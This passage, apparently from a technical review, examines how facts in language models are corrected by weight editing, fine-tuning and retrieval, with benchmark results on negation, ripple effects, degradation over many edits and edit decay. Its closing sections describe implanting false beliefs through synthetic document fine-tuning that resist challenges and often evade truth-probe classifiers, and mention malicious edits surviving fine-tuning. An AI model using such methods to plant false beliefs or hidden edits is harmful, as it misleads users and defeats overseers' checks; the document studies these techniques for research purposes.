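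Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. The Wiki-Counterfact results do not fit this claim, since no method gave the new answer to more than 8.2% of the negated prompts. They write that error rates are usually higher on this dataset than on the others, but their table shows the opposite for negated prompts. These low rates also weaken the explanation that "not" comes too late in the sentence to affect the edited key. The word comes after the name in all four datasets, so later layers must sometimes be able to use it.

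But the low figures do not show that the model handled negation correctly either. After the edit, "French" makes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" true and "English" makes it false, so the model should assign a higher probability to the old answer. On Wiki-Counterfact, the model edited with MEMIT assigned a higher probability to the new answer for 80.3% of the negated prompts, though it seems to have usually written neither answer.

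Liu and colleagues do not report how an unedited model completes the negated prompts, so it is hard to know how much of this failure comes from editing. On ordinary CounterFact prompts, Jeong and colleagues found that an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer less than 1% of the time, so the edits clearly caused the 98.2%. The cause of the 69.4% is less clear, because "not English" is a natural thing to write about a French actress, and an unedited model might write it quite often.

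A second comparison is with facts the model learned in ordinary training. If an unedited model often completes "is not" with "French", the edited fact behaves like any other fact in the model. Some evidence supports this. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models misjudged negated text without any editing, and that using AlphaEdit to insert 1,000 negated facts helped only slightly. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) tested a small model trained on artificial sentences against the rule that P(not A) = 1 - P(A). Its average error was 0.22 before editing and 0.23 afterwards. That model had only 83 million weights and had never learned ordinary English, so the result may not carry over to Llama.

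Liu and colleagues' other test asked the edited model to judge a statement of the new fact, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", as true or false. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct edited with MEMIT on Multi-CounterFact, success was 93.4% when the model had to produce the answer and 37.3% when it had to judge the statement. Success fell less for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 98.2% to 64.6%. Most methods did worse at judging than at producing. In one exception, Qwen edited with EMMET on MQuAKE produced 38.2% of the new answers and judged 74.1% of them true.

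Liu and colleagues lowered these scores by dropping every statement that the model called true both before and after editing. Suppose an unedited model calls 100 out of 1,000 new facts true, and the edited model accepts those 100 and another 300. The edited model accepts 40% of the facts, but its reported score would be 300 out of 900, or 33.3%. The rule sensibly gives an edit no credit for facts the model already accepted. But it also means the 93.4% and the 37.3% cover different sets of facts, so the gap between them overstates the difference between the two tasks. Liu and colleagues also don't report how often the unedited model calls its own original facts true, which would show how much of the gap comes from the task.

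### Consequences that fail to change

An edit can also change too little. If an edit updates the name of a country's prime minister, the model's answer to "Where was the prime minister born?" usually has to change too. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects. Cohen and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, RippleEdits, tests for them with six criteria, which the table illustrates with invented questions.

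| Criterion | Question after an edit naming a new prime minister | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | What office does the new leader hold? | Yes |
| Compositionality I | Where was the country's prime minister born? | Yes |
| Compositionality II | Who is prime minister of the country that contains this city? | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Who is prime minister, using another name for the country? | Yes |
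| Preservation | Who else has held the office? | No |
| Relation specificity | What is the country's capital? | No |

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* applies this benchmark to 100 edits about well-known subjects. Versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 scored between 41% and 65% on relation specificity, so they often gave wrong answers about other properties of the subject. Preservation was perfect. These scores include only edits that worked on the original question, and the number of such edits ranged from 18 to 99, so the scores do not support close comparisons between models.

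*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* compares editing methods with an unedited model on a dataset drawn from RippleEdits. AlphaEdit, which changes the model's weights, had a reliability of 98% but a generality of only 48%, compared with 27% for the unedited model. LightEdit, which finds a stored correction and adds it to the prompt, had a generality of 96%. This suggests that language models can work out many consequences of a new fact when they read it as text, and that they use the fact less well when it is edited into their weights.

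An edit may not carry over to the same question in another language. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) measures how far an edit shifts a model's preference from the old answer to the new one, using the change in the difference between their log-likelihoods. ROME edits made in English to Gemma3-4B produced shifts on CounterFact of 2.58 in English, 0.64 in German, 0.25 in Hindi and less than 0.04 in Urdu and Chinese. Edits made in Chinese transferred better to English, with shifts of 0.98 in Chinese and 0.85 in English.

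MQuAKE, a 2023 benchmark, tests whether a model can combine an edited fact with others to answer multi-hop questions, which need two to four facts. Given ROME's design, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris could fail in two ways. "Which country is the Space Needle in?" contains the tower's name, so the model uses the new location, but its later layers still have to get from Paris to France. A question about the tower that opened for the 1962 World's Fair does not contain the name, so the edited matrix may never receive the edited key.

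*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates these cases, with 240 questions that use the edited fact in the first step and 359 that use it in the second. It prompts the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. A model that can write intermediate steps might do better on the second kind, because it could produce the edited key by writing "Space Needle" itself.

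Multi-hop scores also need an unedited baseline. One part of the benchmark, MQuAKE-T, contains 1,825 cases based on real-world changes, many of which are already in newer models' training data. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) reports that an unedited Qwen2.5-7B answered 60.8% of the two-hop questions correctly. The paper's method, which trains the model on how the new fact replaced the old one, reached a multi-hop accuracy of 85.3% with Llama 3.1, but much of that score may come from knowledge the model had before the edit.

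### Which answers ought to change

All these tests assume that someone can list which answers should change and which should stay the same. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) generates such a list automatically by building a graph of related facts and deriving logical rules from it. This can work for consequences that follow with certainty. Hase and colleagues argue that many consequences are uncertain, so the scope of an edit is often undefined. For example, a model that learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian or both come from somewhere else.

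For example, the edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris does not specify whether the tower was still built for the 1962 World's Fair in Seattle.

| Possible world | Where was the 1962 World's Fair? | Was the tower ever in Seattle? |
|---|---|---|
| The fair took place in Paris | Paris | No |
| Someone moved the tower after the fair | Seattle | Yes |
| The tower opened in Paris for a fair in Seattle | Seattle | No |

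Under a locality test, the correct answer is that the fair stays in Seattle, but under a test of ripple effects it could just as reasonably be that the fair moves to Paris. A model whose answers were consistent with one another could fail either test. But the tower is now in France in all three worlds, so a model that still places it in the United States is clearly wrong. Hase and colleagues' argument therefore applies to part of the scope, and many of the failures on multi-hop questions still count as failures.

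It also applies less to true corrections than to the false facts in most benchmarks. When a country gets a new prime minister, that fact alone does not settle which party governs, but an editor can look that up. The difficulty is practical, because the editor has to think of the related facts and supply them as further edits. Hase and colleagues themselves criticise the reliance on false facts, and cite earlier work that found it easier to insert a falsehood than to correct a model's mistake.

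Some consequences are only probable. Hase and colleagues give the example of a newly discovered species. Learning that it is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. To get exact answers, they built an artificial world in which one property of a person, such as university, influences another, such as occupation. They trained their small model on 204 million tokens of sentences about this world and calculated what an ideal reasoner would conclude after each edit:

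P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | university) × P(university)

The sum runs over all the universities the person might have attended. In an invented example with two universities, 80% of the first's graduates are architects, compared with 10% of the second's. If the edited model gives a 95% probability that someone attended the first, it should give a probability of 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 76.5%, that they are an architect.

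Hase and colleagues edited the model by fine-tuning a rank-one change to its MLP matrices. The edited model always gave the new answer to the edited question, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when the edit should also have changed the most likely answer about a second property of the same person, the model gave the right answer only 1% of the time. They note that a larger model might do better.

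The 1% also depends on the rules of the artificial world. In one test, the edit changed the university of Grace Stone Coates, and the ideal reasoner changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. This happened because the formula calculates her occupation only from her university and does not use the training sentences that state her occupation directly. In the real world, someone who had often read that Coates was a producer would have good reason to still believe it after learning that she had attended a different university.

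## Whether corrections survive later edits and training

A correction that works at first can disappear later. In a neural network, further edits can interfere with it, and fine-tuning can change the weights it relies on. Refitting either kind of model from scratch on new data discards the edited numbers.

### How repeated weight edits damage a model

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*, trace the damage from long runs of edits to two causes. One is that the editing methods ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit continue gradient descent for too long, after the new answer has already become the model's first choice. The table compares the average probability that models gave to facts learned in training with the probability they gave to edited facts. EMMET is a version of ROME that can edit several facts at once.

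| Model | Facts learned in training | Edited with EMMET | Edited with MEMIT | Edited with AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 39% | 98% | 65% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 92% | 75% | 84% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49% | 99% | 77% | 75% |

The other cause is that the edited matrices keep growing. The usual measure of a matrix's size is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. After n updates, the squared norm is

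‖W + Δ₁ + ... + Δₙ‖² = ‖W‖² + Σ‖Δᵢ‖² + overlap terms

The overlap terms are large when the updates point in similar directions. Suppose a matrix with a norm of 100 receives 100 updates, each with a norm of 10 and at right angles to the matrix. The norm rises to about 141 if the updates are also at right angles to one another, and to about 1,005 if they all point the same way.

Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. The norms of the edited matrices roughly doubled with AlphaEdit and grew more than tenfold with MEMIT. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) also found that the norms of edited matrices always rose with all four editing methods it tested, while those of unedited matrices stayed constant.

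Every layer adds to the same hidden state, so a matrix that grows can outweigh the others. In the unedited Llama-3-8B, layer 8's MLP supplied about 1% of the total contribution, measured by norm. After the 10,000 edits, it supplied 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. The five layers that MEMIT had edited together supplied 85%, so the layers that do other work had little influence.

To test this explanation, Gupta and colleagues stopped the gradient descent once the new answer became the most likely. This raised AlphaEdit's reliability after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B from 72.7% to 88.4%, so optimizing each fact less helped the model keep the earlier ones. They also added a penalty, λ‖W' - W‖², to MEMIT's objective to limit how much the matrix could change. They call the combination of early stopping and this penalty ENCORE.

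| Method, after 10,000 edits | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| ENCORE | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% |

These scores come from CounterFact, where random choices would score 50%. MEMIT had reduced the model to about that level. ENCORE kept the average score on six general language tasks close to the original, but its locality score was only ten points above chance. An early version of the paper was titled *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*. The published version makes the weaker claim that the two changes "substantially mitigate" degradation.

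### When models break down

In 2024, researchers found that ROME and MEMIT ruined a model's general abilities within a few hundred sequential edits. AlphaEdit, introduced later that year, raised the limit to about 3,000. *AdaEdit* (Li and Chu, 2025) shows that the older methods can fail suddenly. In Llama-2 7B, the norm of a matrix edited with MEMIT rose from 117 to 122 over the first 100 edits, but reached 6,307 after 500. With ROME, the norm more than doubled within the first 100 edits.

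After 5,000 edits with ROME or MEMIT, Llama-3 8B scored zero on all five tests of general ability. One was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers.

The number of edits at which editing breaks down varies between studies, partly because researchers group edits differently. Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits but changed the weights only 100 times, whereas Li and Chu made 3,000 edits one at a time in their main test. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) used 400 batches of 20 edits, after which the reliability of ROME, MEND and MEMIT was below 50%.

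Whether edits survive also depends on the model and the facts being edited. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to make 20,000 edits in batches of 100. On ZsRE questions, AlphaEdit's reliability was 86.1% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and zero with Mistral-7B. On another set of questions, the same Llama model scored only 4.5%.

### Methods that last longer

Newer methods are designed to keep updates from interfering with one another. Li and Chu found that they could discard 80% of the entries in a MEMIT update without making the edits less effective. Their method, AdaEdit, breaks each update into its main directions, keeps only the largest entries in each, and rescales the result to preserve its magnitude.

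After 3,000 single edits to Llama-3 8B, AdaEdit's reliability on CounterFact was 97.3%, but locality had fallen from 88.7% to 68.2%. After 5,000 edits, the model's MMLU score had dropped from 69.3% to 66.2%, and its score on a school mathematics test from 57.4% to 54.5%. AlphaEdit scored almost as well as AdaEdit on the editing measures and slightly better on two of the five general tests. AdaEdit's advantage was clearer in longer runs of up to 10,000 edits.

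Ma and colleagues studied a technique they call lifelong normalization, which several recent editors use. For each edit, the program takes the MLP's input and the gradient that would move its output towards the new answer. It joins them into one vector, z, and standardises each entry:

z_new = (z - m) / σ

Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all the edits so far. Subtracting the mean removes what the edits have in common. In an invented example, one edit has the gradient (10, 1, 0) and another has (10, 0, 1). They point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. If the mean over many edits is (10, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles.

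The program then calculates the weight change by ridge regression, which penalises large updates. Ma and colleagues prove that updates for unrelated facts approach right angles to each other and that each update's expected size stays bounded. The proof assumes, among other things, that the distribution of the gradients changes more and more slowly. It doesn't limit the sum of the updates, so in the earlier example, 10,000 updates at right angles would still raise the norm from 100 to about 1,005.

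The paper's own method, StableEdit, first makes 2,000 practice edits for the shorter runs and 20,000 for the longest, so that the running averages are reliable from the start. It also adjusts for correlations between the entries of the gradient. These are its results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real changes to facts.

| | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
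| Before editing | 24.9% | 35.5% | 38.9% |
| After 17,000 edits | 81.2% | 76.0% | 45.2% |
| After 500,000 edits | 72.4% | 66.9% | 53.8% |

On a different dataset, the scores stayed fairly stable for up to two million edits, far past the point where older methods collapsed, but the rest of the model may still have changed. As with ZsRE, the locality score counts agreement with the dataset's answers, so it could rise, perhaps because the edits taught the model the expected style of answer. StableEdit stayed close to the original model on five tests of general ability, such as judging sentiment and grammar, but Ma and colleagues ran these tests only up to 30,000 edits.

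A method can also fail after a long stable run. The performance of UltraEdit, a similar method that also uses lifelong normalization, dropped sharply on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct between 400,000 and 500,000 edits. Two older methods that use lifelong normalization, MEND and MALMEN, failed on most of the 20,000-edit tests.

Ma and colleagues also tested StableEdit without normalization. On Mistral-7B, the scores were almost exactly those of the unedited model, with a reliability of 39.13% compared with 39.14%. They describe the result of removing normalization as a collapse, but here the updates had apparently become too small to have any effect. The comparison shows that StableEdit's edits need normalization to work, but it is weak evidence that normalization prevents damage. Measurements on GPT-J are better evidence, because successive updates were nearly at right angles to each other with normalization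 and far from right angles without it.

*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) replays past edits while adding new ones, and reports better generality with 5,000 accumulated edits. In *CaPEdit*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) separate facts, which can change quickly, from knowledge of how to carry out tasks, which they update more slowly. They report a 49.78% improvement in preserving general capabilities, but that figure depends on how much the competing methods had lost, so it does not show how much ability remained.

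### Whether edits survive fine-tuning

Engineers can correct a model by fine-tuning it, and one method has sustained 100,000 corrections, but fine-tuning for another purpose can erase earlier edits. In *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) edited several models with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, then trained them on 170,000 commonsense reasoning examples.

They compared full fine-tuning with two methods that train fewer parameters. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two small trained matrices to them. DoRA is similar but adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. The next table gives reliability on ZsRE after 10,000 edits.

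| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 96.6% | 66.5% | 67.8% | 89.4% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 89.8% | 50.0% | 23.6% | 74.6% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 62.6% | 20.3% | 20.7% | 63.4% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 62.3% | 25.8% | 27.5% | 22.1% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 48.6% | 48.6% | 48.2% | 14.0% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 84.3% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 24.4% |

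Across these three models and different numbers of ZsRE edits, reliability fell by an average of 38% of its starting value after full fine-tuning, and by 29% to 30% after LoRA or DoRA. The loss varied widely between models, with full fine-tuning removing about 5% of the starting reliability in GPT-J and 74% in Llama 2. AlphaEdit's corrections were generally more fragile than MEMIT's after fine-tuning, although AlphaEdit usually does better in long runs of edits, so an engineer who chooses a method for one kind of durability may lose the other.

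The remaining scores also overstate how many edits survived, because an unedited GPT-J already scored 27.2% on ZsRE in Ma and colleagues' tests. If Cheng and colleagues' scoring is comparable, the 23.6% score after DoRA means that almost none of the AlphaEdit corrections survived.

Edits survived better on CounterFact in some models. In GPT-J with 1,000 MEMIT edits, reliability fell only from 100% to 99%. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the difference to CounterFact's test being easier. But in Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, LoRA fine-tuning reduced the CounterFact score from 99.1% to 52.4%, close to chance.

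When fine-tuning erases an edit, the old answer does not always return. For example, one model originally gave Paris as the place where Laurent Cars, a French engraver, worked. An edit changed the answer to Philadelphia, and fine-tuning then changed it to London. Cheng and colleagues noticed, from reading examples by hand, that the edited answers that survived fine-tuning tended to be common words, such as "English" or "piano".

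Freezing the edited layers does not protect the corrections. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the other layers of Llama 2 after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact, reliability fell from 100% to 60.3%. It fell to 57.8% when they fine-tuned only the edited layers. This fits how weight edits work, since training earlier layers can change the key that reaches the edited matrix, and training later layers can change how the model uses the resulting value.

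It is less clear whether fine-tuning some layers does more damage than fine-tuning all of them. For this experiment, the paper reports a reliability of 90.6% after tuning every layer, which would make it the safest choice. But its main results for the same model, editing method and dataset show only 52.4% with LoRA and 56.9% with DoRA. The 90.6% matches the figure for a different model, GPT2-XL, so it may be a mistake. If the main results are right, tuning every layer preserved the edits slightly less well than tuning only some.

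Cheng and colleagues also measured how editing and fine-tuning changed the models' hidden states. Fine-tuning caused larger changes across more layers, in directions nearly at right angles to those of the edits. Fine-tuning can therefore disrupt a correction even when no training example contradicts it, so a developer has to retest corrections after each round. Someone who downloads a model that may contain malicious edits also has to test it after fine-tuning, since some of those edits may remain.

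Editing can also make later training less effective. In 122 of 144 comparisons, the fine-tuned model did worse on the reasoning tasks if it had been edited first.

### Edits to additive models

Wang and colleagues note that users can edit each shape function in an additive model independently, so separate edits do not degrade one another, however many they make. But the effects add up for a patient covered by several edits, which an editor who checks each graph separately could miss. Suppose one edit adds 0.4 to the score for low blood pressure and another adds 0.3 for slow breathing. For a patient with both conditions and a risk of 10%, the first edit alone would raise the risk to 14.2%, the second alone to 13.0%, and both together to 18.3%.

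The order of two edits can matter when they change the same function. In the earlier example with bins scored 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, raising the last bin by 0.3 gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, which is already increasing, so making the function monotone afterwards changes nothing. Making the function monotone first gives 0.2, 0.45 and 0.45, and raising the last bin then gives 0.2, 0.45 and 0.75.

A saved edit lasts until someone edits the function again or refits the model. Refitting on records that still contain the old pattern brings the pattern back, so the team has to repeat ("replay") the edit or build a rule into the training. One data scientist whom Wang and colleagues interviewed had a program that automatically smoothed shape functions, made them monotone and removed the effects of missing values. Such a program can repeat the corrections after every refit. Another data scientist preferred to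 retrain until the model learned the expected patterns, which seemed more "objective".

GAM Changer's edit history is not enough to replay edits on a refitted model, because each entry is a snapshot of the model's scores. Copying those scores into the new model would also restore whatever else the old model had learned about that feature from the old data. A team needs to record the operation, the range in the feature's own units and the reason for the change.

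### When replaying an edit is wrong

Even a well-recorded edit may not suit the new model, because the software chooses the bins from the training data and they can change. An edit recorded as "flatten bins 60 to 66" may cover different ages after a refit. Recording "ages 81 to 87" is safer, but a new bin might run from 80 to 84, and the editor would have to decide whether to include it.

The number of cases in each bin can change the result too. In the monotone example, the bins scored 0.5 and 0.3 had 30 and 10 cases, so the operation set both to 0.45. With 10 and 30 cases, the same command would set both to 0.35.

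A larger problem arises when the pattern itself has changed. Suppose an editor corrected an asthma entry by raising it from -0.5 to 0. After refitting, a program could replay this edit as "set the entry to 0" or "add 0.5", but the two give the same result only if the refitted entry is again -0.5.

| Refitted asthma entry | After "set to 0" | After "add 0.5" |
|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| -0.1 | 0 | +0.4 |
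| +0.3 | 0 | +0.8 |

The entry for asthma might become positive if the hospital collected better data or stopped giving asthma patients such intensive care. Setting the entry to zero would then hide a real danger, and adding 0.5 to it would probably exaggerate the danger.

An edited model can also change the records used to refit it. The sepsis model learned from doctors' decisions about whom to treat. If doctors followed its edited scores, they would treat more of the children whose scores the physician had raised, and the next model would learn part of the edit from their decisions. Reapplying an edit that adds a fixed amount would then count that part twice.

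If a constraint is built into training, there is no need to reapply edits each time the model is retrained, although the model can still reproduce the forbidden effect through correlated features. The constraint can also remain after the reason for it no longer applies. This is harder to notice than an outdated edit, because the refitted graph never shows the pattern that the constraint forbids. An editor who reapplies edits after retraining can first look at the new, unedited graph and check whether the original reason still applies.

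The same problem arises when a developer trains a new language model from scratch. The old weight changes are useless because the new model has different keys and values. Engineers can keep a list of the corrected facts and calculate new edits from it, but they first need to check which facts are out of date and which the new model already gets right.

Wang and colleagues planned a hospital version of the edited sepsis model in 2022, but no follow-up appears to have been published on how it performed or whether anyone refitted it and kept the physician's edits. The argument that edits to additive models last is therefore based on how the models work rather than on years of experience using them.

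## Fine-tuning and retraining as ways to correct a language model

Researchers developed weight editing partly because ordinary fine-tuning seemed to correct facts badly. Papers on editing usually included fine-tuning as a weak baseline and blamed overfitting and forgetting for its low scores. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of this failure came from how editing researchers set up the training.

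### One correction at a time or repeated passes

Earlier editing studies fine-tuned a model on one correction until the model had learned it, then moved to the next and never went back. Yang and colleagues call this order depth-first. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, updating the model slightly on each example in the set, then shuffling the set and repeating.

Suppose a team has 1,000 corrections and trains for 25 steps on each. In depth-first order, 24,975 steps on other corrections follow the last step on the first one, and any of them can undo the first correction. In breadth-first order, with the same amount of training, the program returns to every correction within 2,000 steps.

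Yang and colleagues changed only this order in several existing fine-tuning methods. The table gives their results for the FT-M method on ZsRE questions. General ability is the average score on five tests, including school mathematics and translation.

| Model | Reliability, one at a time | Reliability, repeated passes | General ability, one at a time | General ability, repeated passes | General ability before editing |
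|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.3% | 99.7% | 28.3 | 39.3 | 57.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1% | 100% | 18.1 | 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 99.8% | 25.4 | 34.3 | 58.5 |

To check that later corrections were overwriting earlier ones, they divided 1,000 corrections into five groups and tracked each group's score. In depth-first order, the early groups' scores started high and fell as training moved on to later groups. With repeated passes, all five scores rose together.

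The change of order did not help every method enough. FT-L stayed near zero because it trains on only the last token of each answer, and RoseLoRA never exceeded 5% because it changes too few weights. Repeated passes also left FT-M's general ability far below that of the unedited models. Yang and colleagues traced this loss to updating the weights after every correction. Averaging the gradients from a batch of corrections before each update improved general ability substantially but slightly reduced generality.

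### LocFT-BF

Yang and colleagues then looked for the best weights to train. In Llama-3-8B they tried 160 locations, five in each of 32 layers. Almost every location gave near-perfect reliability, which fits the finding by Hase and colleagues that causal tracing does not predict where edits will work. The locations differed more in their side effects. Early layers tended to give better generality, while later layers did less damage to general ability. Yang and colleagues prioritized general ability and chose one MLP matrix in layer 22.

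They call the resulting method LocFT-BF (localized fine-tuning, breadth-first). They compared it with six editing methods on 3,000 corrections, using three models and three datasets. The edited models had to write their answers without help, as in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. These are results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ZsRE. RLEdit trains a second network to compute the updates.

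| Method | Reliability | Generality | General ability | Seconds per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7 | 9.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7 | 12.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4 | 0.6 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9% | 22.7% | 55.9 | 0.2 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 | 0.3 |

LocFT-BF had the highest reliability in all nine combinations of model and dataset, always above 98%. Its lead over the best editing method averaged 33.7 percentage points and ranged from 5.5 to 58.5. General ability fell by 2 to 3.5 points in Mistral-7B and hardly changed in the other two models. LocFT-BF had the highest generality in only six of the nine combinations, and with Qwen2.5-7B on CounterFact it scored 11.8%, compared with 40.9% for MEMIT.

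Yang and colleagues also made 100,000 corrections to Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Reliability stayed nearly perfect and the models kept their general ability, although generality declined. Models edited with RLEdit or UltraEdit lost general ability sharply after about 20,000 corrections. In a separate test, the team made 1,000 corrections each to Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Reliability was at least 98.6% at every size, and the largest model's general ability fell by only about one point. This test does not show whether a 72-billion-weight model would still work well after 100,000 corrections.

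These results make fine-tuning the better way to add a large set of answers to a model, but Yang and colleagues did not measure locality. Jeong and colleagues later found that LocFT-BF can change nearly all of a model's unrelated predictions. A model can keep its average exam score even when many of its individual answers change.

Repeated passes also require the team to have all the corrections at once. Yang and colleagues point out that corrections rarely arrive one by one, and that later batches can be added to a model. But if a team trains on each week's batch and then discards it, later training could overwrite those corrections, just as one correction overwrote another in depth-first order.

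### Half a million changes from Wikidata

In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) studied corrections that arrive in successive batches. They compared snapshots of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024 and turned the changes into a benchmark called WikiBigEdit. It has 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight batches of between 27,000 and 122,000. Before any update, the models tested answered only about 18% of the questions correctly. Many of the changes concern old and obscure facts, such as the name of Omar Khayyám's doctoral adviser, so the benchmark tests adding knowledge as much as correcting it.

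Thede and colleagues used five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates, as they had in earlier studies. WISE did not collapse, but its performance fell back to that of the unedited model within 10,000 updates.

Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA did better. It worked well for about the first 100,000 updates, then declined to the starting level or below it. Merging, which blends the new LoRA weights with the earlier ones after each batch, prevented this decline. It did worse than plain fine-tuning at first, but overtook it after about 100,000 updates and remained stable to the end.

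The most accurate method did not change the model's weights. Like LightEdit, it stored corrections and added relevant ones to the prompt, choosing the two most similar to each new question. This retrieval method was nearly perfect on the original questions and scored 78.6% on rewordings and 66.2% on questions written in the voice of a character such as a pirate. It took up to twice as long to answer. Its scores on rewordings of older facts also fell as more corrections were stored, because the search returned more irrelevant entries.

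Retrieval hardly helped with questions that combine two updates. To name the manufacturer of the device that podcasts are named after, for example, a model needs one stored fact linking podcasts to the iPod and another linking the iPod to Apple. The question doesn't mention the iPod, so the search is unlikely to find the second fact. The search found both facts for only about 10% of such questions, and even then the models often failed to combine them.

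Thede and colleagues conclude that current editing methods are unsuitable for updates on this scale. That was fair for the methods they tested, but StableEdit has since sustained 500,000 of these updates. Their comparison also favoured fine-tuning in the way Yang and colleagues describe, because the LoRA training made ten passes over each batch.

### Corrections written as passages

A correction may be a paragraph of connected statements instead of one short answer. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025) tested fine-tuning on this kind of text in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*. They compared each edited model's answers with reference answers, scoring meaning and wording separately, then averaged the scores for the original questions, rewordings and unrelated questions.

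The researchers tested their version of fine-tuning on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a dataset based on CounterFact. When they edited one passage at a time, it scored 85.1 for meaning and 71.3 for wording, while AnyEdit, the best earlier editing method for passages, scored 80.7 and 62.2. Fine-tuning's average lead grew from 6.8 points to 10.8 with larger batches, although both methods became less accurate.

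Xiong and colleagues attribute fine-tuning's earlier failures to four settings: which answer tokens the training uses, how many layers it changes, which part of a layer it changes, and whether the examples follow the model's normal chat format. The choice of answer tokens mattered most. Training the same matrix on every token of the answer, instead of only the final one, raised the overall meaning score from 37.6 to 85.1. FT-L had the same problem in the study by Yang and colleagues because it trained on only the final token.

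Xiong and colleagues also measured side effects. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on a sample of multiple-choice questions by only 0.35 percentage points. But when the model wrote full answers to unrelated questions, their similarity to the unedited model's answers was 80.4 out of 100 for meaning and 48.5 for wording. Different wording is not necessarily a mistake, but the score for meaning suggests that some answers changed in substance. Fine-tuning's higher overall score came with some loss of locality, as AnyEdit preserved unrelated answers better in three of the four combinations of model and dataset.

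### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

A model can repeat a new fact when asked but ignore it in every other task. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed tests for what they call belief depth, or how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by three methods.

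The first method was a persuasive instruction at the start of the conversation, chosen from 20 candidates. The second was AlphaEdit, and the third was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which another language model writes about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, from an imaginary world where the fact is true. Engineers then fine-tune the target model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

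One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested whether the edited model used this claim when writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating what a bakery spends on oven maintenance. They then challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false and asking it to reason from first principles, by asking it to find errors in a passage that assumed the false fact, and by having a second model argue against the fact for four rounds.

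AlphaEdit did poorly on all these tests, often implanting one aspect of a fact without changing related answers. Prompted models used the facts in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Models fine-tuned on synthetic documents used most of the facts and defended them. Giving a fine-tuned reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens to reconsider made almost no difference.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the model's hidden states. After prompting or document fine-tuning, these classifiers usually labelled the implanted facts as true. In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained classifiers specifically to separate the false facts from the true ones. They tested each classifier on a topic it had not seen. The table shows the results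 for document fine-tuning.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the stricter classifier detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
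| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

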